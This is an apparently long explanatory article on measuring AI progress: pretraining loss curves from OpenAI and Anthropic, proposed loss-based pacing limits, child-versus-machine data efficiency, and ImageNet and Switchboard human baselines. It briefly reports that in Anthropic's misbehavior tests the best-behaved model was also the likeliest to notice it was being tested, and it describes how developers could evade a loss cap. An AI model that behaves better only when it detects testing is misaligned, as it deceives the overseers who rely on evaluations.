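GPT-3.5's perplexity is e^0.99, or 2.69, and GPT-6.2 Astra's is e^0.761, or 2.14. A perplexity of 2.69 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equivalent to a choice among 2.69 equally likely options.

The small drop in average loss over four years can hide a large improvement on the difficult tokens, because most of a program is easy to predict. Programmers repeat the same names and phrases. Suppose nine tokens in ten are certain and all the loss comes from the tenth. A loss of 0.99 then means that the model gave the correct tenth token a probability of about 1 in 20,000. A loss of 0.76 means about 1 in 2,000, which is ten times higher.

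METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, analyzed the figures two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots loss against release date and fits two straight lines with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model. With so few models, the ratio depends a good deal on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

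Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and the change of slope affects how soon that would happen. Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732 in November 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four if loss fell by 0.156 a year. At the old rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and nearly two and a half years to reach 0.68.

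### Why the curve bent

Under scaling laws, progress should slow rather than accelerate, since each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of parameters, text and computation. Either OpenAI increased these inputs extremely fast or its methods improved. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training computation in place of dates, which would help to separate these explanations. AI itself may also have helped. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

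A less dramatic reading is that the years before 2026 were unusually slow. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because OpenAI was making nearly all its progress in post-training. If so, some of the later models' gains would come from returning to neglected work. A slow early period also inflates the ratio of the recent slope to the earlier one. If loss had fallen by 0.05 a year before the break, the recent slope would be three times as steep instead of seven times.

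The measurement could be at fault. OpenAI switched to a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o in 2024, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model's total surprise on the file is 910, its loss, or average surprise per token, is 0.91. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of 1.01. A better model could therefore appear not to have improved. This might explain part of the flat stretch, but not the steep fall two years later.

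The philosopher Toby Ord suggested another possibility, that recent models do better on code because developers now train them on more of it. The objection is serious in principle. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared small models trained on different collections of text by their benchmark scores rather than their loss, because a fixed test would favor whichever collection resembled it most. They found that better data improved pretraining efficiency more than better model designs did between 2019 and 2025. In practice, the choice of test text may matter less than Ord feared. Ivanov measured loss on web pages, on code and on a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended, and the three results agreed closely. This suggests that code is not an unusual type of test text, though OpenAI's own small sample of it could still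 be peculiar.

Strangely, other measures of progress sped up at a different time than OpenAI's loss did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found a similar change in three of four measures and linked it to the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat throughout that period. It began to fall steeply in 2026, but according to Techkoll, neither Epoch's index nor METR's showed a matching change.

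METR researchers have suggested an explanation, which they present as a hypothesis. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and some models make much better use of the extra words than others. OpenAI's gains may have come mainly from this skill in 2024 and 2025 and from better prediction in 2026, so overall scores could have risen steadily even as the source of the improvement changed. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, nostalgebraist adds that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's alone and that Anthropic's models had a similar one in late 2025. He suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later. If so, an industry-wide trend can mostly reflect which company is in the lead.

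### Anthropic's reply

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who had worked out the 2020 scaling law, answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, lists losses of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models in 2024 and early 2025, 0.250 in April 2026, and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. METR sees an acceleration in this curve too, but a less clear one than in OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026.

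Loss can be meaningfully compared only between models from the same company. Anthropic and OpenAI used different test text, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict. Claude's lower numbers therefore don't establish that it predicts better than GPT. Even within one company, differences in loss often don't match differences in capability, as some of the figures that 机器之心 collected show. The capability scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index.

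| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, because it had gone through far more reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Over the longer run, however, the models with the lowest loss are also the most capable, and the table contains no evidence that post-training alone could have taken GPT-4o's base model to a score of 176.

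Kaplan was responding to a graph and to Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not exceed them until they could better understand and monitor their models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be. He also prefers it to counting computation, since better methods now account for most of the growth in capability. However, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable.

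A limit on pretraining perplexity would also be easy to evade. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer could let the loss get worse while giving up almost nothing, for example by changing the last phase of pretraining in a way that later reinforcement learning makes up for. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but if it gives "Z" a probability of zero, its loss on a Z is −ln(0), which is infinite, and so is its average loss on any text that contains one.

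Kaplan still worries that a cap on loss would push developers toward small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which he thinks is riskier. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the model with the weakest base scored 3.19 for bad behavior, and the one with the strongest scored 2.67. He rightly calls this preliminary, because the best-behaved model was also the most likely to notice it was being tested. He would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of finished models, including how much they speed up AI research.

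### No mark for human level

Pachocki writes of the abilities he expects at 0.68 to 0.70, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. This unpredictability is the main weakness of loss as a milestone. A developer can forecast that next year's model will reach 0.70 and be fairly confident that it will be more capable than this year's, without knowing whether it could run a laboratory or manage a building site.

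The floor doesn't help measure progress either. Larsen and colleagues list its unknown position among the difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. OpenAI's models have little left to learn from the company's code if the floor is 0.65, but a great deal if it is 0.4. Even a model at the floor would only be a perfect predictor of that code, and no one has shown how close to perfect a system must be before it can do most intellectual work.

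Human performance at predicting text is a poor benchmark for human-level AI. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked volunteers to predict the next token of ordinary web text, and the volunteers did worse than even small versions of GPT-3. Machines had therefore passed human level on this task by 2020, when GPT-3 still got most four-digit addition problems wrong.

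## How machine learning compares with a child's

People are worse than small language models at predicting the next word of a text, yet they learn to talk from far less language. Infants were the original inspiration for unsupervised learning. LeCun and others hoped that a machine could learn how the world works by watching it, as a baby seems to. Machines have reached the milestone if it means learning a great deal from unlabelled data, but the evidence is much less favorable if it means learning what a child does from the same input.

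### Words heard and pictures seen

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 26 to 91 million by age 13. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) gives a higher figure, about 50 million by age five. A hundred million words by adolescence is a reasonable round estimate.

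Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words if a token averages three-quarters of a word. A 13-year-old has heard about a hundred million words, so Chinchilla's training text had 10,000 words for each one the child has heard. BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, makes the same comparison. The gap has since grown. Alibaba trained Qwen3, an open model from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which would take a child hearing 7 million words a year almost four million years to hear.

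LeCun reverses the comparison by counting what a child sees. In 2024 he estimated the visual data that reach a four-year-old's brain:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million nerve fibers × 10 bytes per second ≈ 10^15 bytes

The total hours are based on the child being awake for about eleven hours a day, and the fiber count includes both optic nerves. He estimated that the training text of a large language model contains 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. On these figures, the child has taken in about fifty times as much data as the model.

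The answer depends heavily on the figure of ten bytes per second. In later talks LeCun used one byte, which cuts the child's total to about 10^14 bytes, close to the amount of text used to train the largest models. The total also measures what the nerves can carry, and much of that, like the video bits in the cake analogy, is repetition or detail that teaches the child nothing. Children born blind get none of this visual data but still learn to talk and reason.

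Machines also have plenty of video to learn from. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, the video system that predicts in an abstract space, on more than a million hours of video. That is over sixty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, though the system's input is much coarser than what a child sees.

### One child's recordings

Vong and colleagues tested how much a network could learn from one child's experience. Their data came from a camera that the child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They used 61 hours of video, about 1 percent of his waking life in that period, which gave them 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The network learned by a contrastive method like SimCLR's, but it matched each frame with the words someone was saying at that moment, without labels showing which object a word referred to.

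In the test, the network had to match a word to one of four pictures, so guessing would score 25 percent.

| Network | Frames from the child's recordings | Objects on a white background |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with words and frames shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The shuffled version scored close to chance, so the network had learned from words and sights occurring together. In familiar surroundings it nearly matched CLIP. But its knowledge of many words, such as "button" and "spoon", carried over poorly to new pictures, and on the white backgrounds it got more than half the trials right for only 16 of 64 words. Some of its errors came from the child's habits. People said "hand" mainly when he was playing with sand, and the network linked the word to the sand.

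It's hard to say whether this comparison favors the child or the machine. The network had a hundredth of the child's experience, saw only still frames and couldn't reach for anything. But it received speech already divided into written words and went over the same recordings many times. It also benefited from the child's choices about where to look. Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that today's models get more input than they need to generalize meaningfully, a claim that the first column of the table supports better than the second.

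In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained networks on about 200 hours of head-camera video from one child, without language. Their best networks learned broad categories without labels and averaged about 70 percent of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. Networks trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture got the rough outline and color of an object right but reproduced fine detail poorly. Because the network designs were generic, Orhan and Lake concluded that networks can learn broadly useful representations from a child's visual experience without much built-in knowledge.

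### Language models on a child's ration of words

BabyLM began in 2023 and has one track limited to 10 million words of text and another to 100 million. Its main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

According to Bazin and colleagues, the best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and only 86 percent after 100 million. Individual people score about 90. A machine can evidently learn most of basic grammar from the amount of language a young child hears.

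The models did worse on the rarer constructions that linguists cite when they argue that children are born with constraints on grammar. One example is turning "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question. A rule that moves the first "is" to the front produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children avoid this mistake by moving the "is" of the main clause, which requires a grasp of the sentence's structure. Models trained on transcripts of conversations with children failed to follow the structural rule, and others hardly beat chance at forming questions, even when trained on 50 million words.

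Training on speech to children did not consistently help either. Two models of the same design got the same BLiMP score, although one was trained on 4.3 million words of such speech and the other on as much text from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and language models learn in different ways. They say the results neither refute nor prove the case for innate grammar. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) are more positive about the first competition, in which models learned robust generalizations from a human-sized amount of text, but they agree that the models did not yet learn them in a humanlike way.

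Progress since then has been slow. In the 100-million-word track in 2025, the top competition entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while a version of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, scored 63.0. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, also concluded that models trained on so little text do not reliably learn from examples in a prompt the way GPT-3 did. Earlier research had found that the mechanism this requires forms only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Adding pictures hasn't helped so far. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, report that no entry trained on images and text has beaten the organizers' baselines, though the 2025 organizers partly blamed the image data they had supplied.

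An AI system called the Qiushi Engine built the model that led the 10-million-word track on September 8, 2026. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* how their system read the literature, designed methods and ran the experiments. Its model averaged 42.25 over nine measures, some of which compare models with human readers and learners. The ten models in their comparison scored 67 to 73 percent on BLiMP. They scored 17 to 29 percent on tracking objects as people move them between boxes, where guessing among five answers would give 20 percent, and 36 to 41 percent on everyday physical common sense, where guessing would give 37.5. More text helps only a little with knowledge of the world. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a top score of 59.5 percent on one such test in the 100-million-word track, where guessing would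 give 50.

These grammar scores are lower than GPT-BERT's 81 percent, probably in part because competitors have been allowed only about ten passes through their text since 2025. Choshen and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a child to hear every sentence hundreds of times. Ten passes through 10 million words still expose a model to 100 million words, which gives machines an advantage over children.

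### Tests borrowed from infant research

Psychologists can't ask a baby whether a ball may pass through a wall. Instead, they stage the event with a hidden trick and time how long the baby looks. Babies tend to look longer at impossible events, which suggests that they expected something else. Researchers have adapted this method to video models by treating prediction error as surprise:

surprise = distance between the predicted and the actual description of the next frames

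A model with the right expectations should have a larger error on the impossible video of a matched pair.

V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, passed IntPhys, an early version of this test, almost perfectly. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido et al., 2025) argued from this that a general learning principle is enough, without hardwired knowledge about objects. But the IntPhys videos were simple. The same laboratory then made IntPhys 2, with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that go out of view for longer. It tests whether a model expects objects to persist when hidden, keep their shape, move continuously and block one another. Each scene has four videos. For example, a ball either changes course or rolls straight on, with or without a brick in its way. Each movement is possible in one setting and impossible in the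 other, so a model can't succeed by learning which movements look odd.

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, report these scores:

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not given | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

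V-JEPA's near-perfect score evidently depended on the scenes being simple. Each human answer was the majority vote of annotators, so the table doesn't show how a baby would do. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also old by late-2026 standards.

Newer studies have looked inside video models for physical knowledge that their prediction errors might not reveal. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of several video models. On IntPhys 2, the classifiers told possible from impossible events with roughly 55 to 68 percent accuracy.

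In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) questioned whether prediction error measures physical surprise. They made videos in which a sphere falls toward either a solid platform or an opening, then either stops at that level or keeps falling.

| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
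| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error whenever the sphere stopped, whether or not anything blocked it. With a threshold set on separate videos, the method labelled about 69 percent of the possible events as impossible. In another experiment, with a smaller version of V-JEPA 2, repeating a single frame often produced a higher error than the original video of objects interacting. Babies may also look longer for other reasons, but psychologists have spent decades ruling these out.

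Models can match people's accuracy on some physical reasoning tasks involving videos, but they get there differently, according to *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026). Training models on what a child sees doesn't appear to close the gap on IntPhys 2. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reports no significant improvement from training V-JEPA on children's head-camera video.

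### What evolution contributed

One objection to the comparison is that a baby's brain doesn't start from scratch. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this case in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). Many animals are competent almost from birth. A colt can stand within hours, and a spider hatches ready to hunt. Zador concluded that most animal behavior comes from genetically specified wiring, and that training a network resembles evolution as much as an animal's learning. On this view, researchers should compare a model's trillions of tokens with hundreds of millions of years of natural selection plus a childhood.

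Zador also calculated how much the genes can pass on. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, which comes to less than a gigabyte. To list every connection in the brain, he estimated, would take

10^14 synapses × 37 bits ≈ 3.7 × 10^15 bits

or about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genes must therefore contain compact rules for building a brain that learns the right things quickly. He called this limit the genomic bottleneck, and suggested that AI researchers look for similar rules.

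This argument explains why children need so little data, but the genome's small size limits how much it can explain. A genome of about a gigabyte can't hold anything close to the contents of a language model's training text, and evolution can't have prepared anyone for chemistry or programming, which are too recent. Yet students learn these subjects from a few shelves of books. So what evolution supplied includes a general ability to learn efficiently, which the machines lack.

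A more practical response is that data efficiency doesn't matter where data are plentiful. An employer who needs a contract translated doesn't care how many sentences the translator has read, and that number is also irrelevant to a definition of human-level AI based on work. A developer pays for pretraining once and can then run the model for millions of users. GPT-3's use of examples in its prompt also suggests that pretraining on a lot of data can produce a fast learner, much as evolution did.

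For text and code, this response has worked well. It works less well where records are scarce, as with rarely written languages, new types of machines, or the habits of a particular office. A human-level system would have to handle many such cases, because a lot of ordinary work depends on things nobody has written down.

### Learning on the job

Machine learning also differs from a child's in when it takes place. Vong and colleagues point out that children learn continually from an ongoing stream of experience, whereas they trained their network repeatedly on a fixed set of recordings. Commercial language models have a similar limitation. Developers normally leave a model's parameters unchanged while people use it, so a correction on Monday does not change the parameters it uses on Tuesday.

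The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on whatever it encounters, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task damages old skills because the same parameters store both. Yang and colleagues found this problem in 2026 even at BabyLM's small scale, where training on one kind of relation could make a model worse at ordinary language. Sometimes further training restored a model's performance on familiar items but not its ability to apply the skill to new names. Penalizing changes in the model's predictions on ordinary text while it learned the new material raised its overall score in the competition slightly, from 42.02 to 42.25.

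Developers mostly work around the lack of continual learning by having the program save corrections as text and add them to the prompt when they seem relevant. This works well for facts such as a client's name or a preferred spelling. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that it works badly for skills. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once and then giving the next student written notes on what went wrong, and said that nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes were. He considered the lack of continual learning a major obstacle to replacing human workers.

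Longer prompts and frequent new releases make this limitation matter less. If a month of a project's documents fits in the prompt, and a new model is released soon afterwards, an employer may rarely notice that the parameters never changed. That depends on the job. A programmer's work leaves a written record that a model can reread, but much of what a nurse learns about a ward, or a carpenter about a particular kind of wood, is never written down.

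## Object recognition and speech recognition: the record of error rates

People who use a trained machine usually care more about how often it is wrong than about how it learned. Researchers had measured error rates in object recognition and speech recognition for years before machines matched people at either task. These records show how quickly machines can improve from poor to human-level performance, and how much the date they reach human level can depend on the human baseline chosen.

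### ImageNet from 2010 to 2017

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people sorted into over 20,000 categories. Its annual contest used 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training and 100,000 others for testing. A program is right if any of its five guesses matches the label on record, so

top-5 error = photographs with no matching guess / photographs tested

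The extra guesses help because many photographs show several objects but have only one recorded label. If that label is "desk", a program that also names the laptop, the screen and the mouse is still counted as correct.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the winning results up to 2014, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives those for 2015 and 2017. The February 2015 result comes from a paper published outside the contest.

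| Date | System | Top-5 error | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | Hand-designed image features and a simple classifier |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | Richer statistical summaries of such features |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | A large neural network trained on graphics processors |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Several large networks averaged together |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | A deeper and wider network |
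| February 2015 | Microsoft | 4.94% | Better network units and starting values |
| Late 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 152 layers, with shortcuts between them |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | Layers that adjust the weight of their own features |

The largest drop in error rates came in 2012. Until then, researchers had written the rules that turned pixels into features, such as the directions of edges in each patch, and the program learned only to sort the results. AlexNet, a convolutional network, learned the features too. A convolutional network slides small grids of adjustable numbers across the picture. Because each grid is the same at every position, a network that learns to detect a curved edge in one corner can detect it anywhere.

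The runner-up in 2012 still used hand-designed features and had an error rate of 26.2 percent, no better than the previous year's winner. Almost all of that year's improvement therefore came from the neural network. This result led other teams to switch, and in 2013 the vast majority of entries were convolutional networks. The organizers ended the classification contest after 2017.

### The person behind the human figure

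The human error rate of 5.1 percent comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test photograph next to the 1,000 category names, each with 13 example pictures. The annotator practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500, averaging about a minute each. A second annotator practised on only 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0 percent wrong. Nearly half of these mistakes came from not noticing that the right category was on the list.

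GoogLeNet had an error rate of 6.8 percent on the first annotator's photographs, but its mistakes differed from the annotator's. About 37 percent of the person's errors were confusions between similar kinds of animal or object, which is unsurprising because the list includes more than 120 breeds of dog. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, and the person made no errors of that kind. The contest therefore gave machines considerable credit for distinguishing dog breeds, a skill few people need.

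With 1,500 photographs, chance alone could move the human figure by about 1.1 percentage points either way. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), by Kaiming He and colleagues, reported 4.94 percent, the first published result below 5.1, but the difference was far too small to show that the machine was better than even this one annotator. ResNet's 3.57 percent is more convincing. Kaiming He's team also wrote that the 4.94 percent result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general.

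AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) adds a baseline for people with no training. Five of its staff and their friends tried the task without a time limit. They classified 74 to 89 percent of the photographs correctly, with a median of 81 percent, or an error rate of 19 percent. AlexNet was the first contest entry to do better. AI Impacts concludes that machines took more than 14 years to match untrained people and then three years, from 2012 to 2015, to match a trained person.

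The first interval is less certain than the three-year one, because the three-year interval uses a single test. The first starts no later than 1998, with an early network called LeNet, but ImageNet didn't exist until 2009, and nobody knows how LeNet's contemporaries would have scored on it. The contest was only two years old when AlexNet passed the untrained group. The three-year interval would be shorter if the second annotator represented trained people, since Clarifai's 11.7 percent in 2013 was already slightly better than that annotator's 12.0.

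### Switchboard from 1995 to 2017

Switchboard is a set of telephone conversations recorded in the early 1990s between strangers who were given a topic to discuss. It was hard for machines to transcribe because people on the phone hesitate, interrupt each other and correct themselves. In *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015) trace the word error rate, the share of words transcribed incorrectly, back to 1995.

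| Date | Team | Word error rate | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | A leading system of the time | 43% | Statistical models of short stretches of sound |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% | "Careful engineering" of such models |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2%, on a different test set | Better training of such models |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | Several neural networks combined, with stronger language models |
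| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | More varied networks for both sound and language |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | Improved networks, including a ResNet |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | Further combination of networks |

Speech recognition had its equivalent of AlexNet in 2011, when Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft replaced the older statistical model of sounds with a deep neural network. The error rate fell from about 24 percent to about 16. Elaborate systems of the older kind had already reached about 15 percent by 2004, but the experiment compared simple systems of both kinds to isolate the effect of the network. Karnofsky's comparison of 24 percent in 2011 with 8 percent in 2015 makes progress look faster than it was, because the first figure comes from a simple system of the older kind and the second from an elaborate new one.

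The IBM team behind the best speech recognition system overestimated both the time and the training data needed to reach human accuracy on Switchboard. In May 2015, it predicted that machines would get there within the next decade, most likely with several orders of magnitude more training data. Seventeen months later, Microsoft announced that its system had reached human accuracy. IBM's own 2017 system cut the error rate from 8.0 to 5.5 percent using the same 1,975 hours of transcribed calls as in 2015.

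### How accurately people transcribe a phone call

For years, researchers cited a human error rate of 4 percent. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced this number to a paper that credited it to a "personal communication", and found no firmer source. They decided to measure human performance on the test recordings.

Microsoft already sent dozens of hours of speech to a transcription company every week, and one week the team included the test calls without comment. As usual, one professional transcribed each recording and another corrected the result. Their error rate on Switchboard was 5.9 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for Microsoft's system, a difference of about 20 words in roughly 21,400.

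IBM thought 5.9 percent was too high for the human error rate. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues hired three transcribers with strong records, who listened to each recording three or four times and spent 12 to 14 hours on every hour of audio. A fourth, more senior transcriber then checked their work. According to *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021), IBM's transcribers also knew they were taking part in an experiment, while Microsoft's did not.

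The three transcribers finished with error rates of 5.1, 5.2 and 5.6 percent. IBM used the best of these as its human baseline and concluded that its own system, at 5.5, had not reached human level, though it had beaten one of the three. Microsoft had measured ordinary professional work, which is the useful comparison for a company deciding whether to replace its transcription service. IBM had measured about the best that professionals can do with plenty of time, which is more useful for judging how well people understand speech.

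Microsoft's and IBM's estimates of human error differed much more on CallHome, a companion test of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's transcribers had an error rate of 11.3 percent and its system 11.0. IBM's best transcriber had an error rate of only 6.8 percent, largely because he or she left out fewer words, while IBM's system had 10.3. Saon's team called human parity on CallHome "a distant dream". They also found that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appeared in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations, which made machines look better than they were.

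The date when machines reached human level is therefore different for each baseline.

| Test and human baseline | Human error | Machines first matched it |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untrained people | 19% | 2012 |
| ImageNet, annotator with 100 practice photographs | 12.0% | 2013 |
| ImageNet, annotator with 500 practice photographs | 5.1% | February 2015 |
| Switchboard, routine transcription | 5.9% | October 2016 |
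| Switchboard, best careful transcriber | 5.1% | August 2017 |
| CallHome, routine transcription | 11.3% | October 2016 |
| CallHome, best careful transcriber | 6.8% | Not by March 2017 |

The dispute changes the date when machines caught up with humans on Switchboard by only ten months, so a forecaster can largely ignore it there. It matters more on CallHome, because whether machines had caught up at all depends on which side is right.

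### Speakers outside the test

Even a careful human baseline doesn't show how well a system will perform on speakers unlike those in the test. Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested five speech recognizers on recorded interviews with Black and white Americans. The recognizers came from Amazon, Apple, Google, and the two companies that had argued over human parity, IBM and Microsoft. Their average word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers, both several times the 5 percent that Microsoft had reached on Switchboard.

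Developers have since replaced these systems, often with models pretrained on untranscribed speech, so the 2020 percentages are a poor guide to the current gap. The difference in difficulty between formal and casual speech has lasted longer. *Beyond Fresh Starts* (2026), a study of speech recognition for voice assistants, still uses both telephone tests and treats CallHome as generally harder, because friends and relatives interrupt each other and change the subject more often.

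### New photographs and better labels

A program can also do well on a test because researchers have spent years adjusting their designs to it. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked for this by building a new test, ImageNetV2, from new photographs, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy, counting only a program's first guess, was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test than on the original.

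The ranking of models hardly changed on the new photographs, and each point gained on the old ones went with more than a point on the new ones. If adjustment to the old test had caused the drop in accuracy, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had had the longest time to adapt to it. The progress was real, but the scores had overstated how well the programs would do on new pictures. Recht's team attributed the drop to slightly harder photographs. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) found another cause: more of the new photographs contain several objects, so a program more often names something that is in the picture but is marked wrong.

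Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, corrected for this and measured human accuracy again. They went through about 40,000 photographs and recorded every acceptable label. Five people then trained on practice photographs, with extra drills on dogs, monkeys and insects, before labelling 1,000 old and 1,000 new photographs over 28 days.

| | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNetV2 |
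|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard network | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| Best model tested, from 2020 | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Lowest-scoring person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Highest-scoring person on ImageNet | 97.3% | 96.5% |

All five people did about equally well on both sets, while every model did worse on the new one. All five beat the models of early 2015, so on this evidence machines reached a well-trained person's level around 2020, five years later than the date usually given. On everyday objects, excluding animals, the best person scored above 99 percent on both sets, while the best model scored 95 percent on the original set and 89 percent on the new one.

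This comparison somewhat favors the people. All five co-wrote the study and decided which labels counted as correct. Three had also reviewed the test photographs before, but to guard against memorization, Shankar and colleagues made them wait six months and recruited the other two. The steadiness of human scores across the two sets is harder to dismiss, because the two newcomers' scores were steady too.

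By 2025 the gap was much smaller. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a model that learned from 5.4 billion captioned web images and some video, without training on ImageNet's labels. It scored 85.4 percent on ImageNet and 80.2 on ImageNetV2, a difference of about five points. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the label on record, so these scores can't be compared with the human scores above.

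ImageNet's labels now limit what it can measure. For *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels and found that recent models had improved much less than the old labels suggested. By 2022, the best models scored above 97 percent when any acceptable label counted as correct. *When does dough become a bagel?*, a review of the answers still marked wrong, found that nearly half were correct but 40 percent were obviously wrong to a person.

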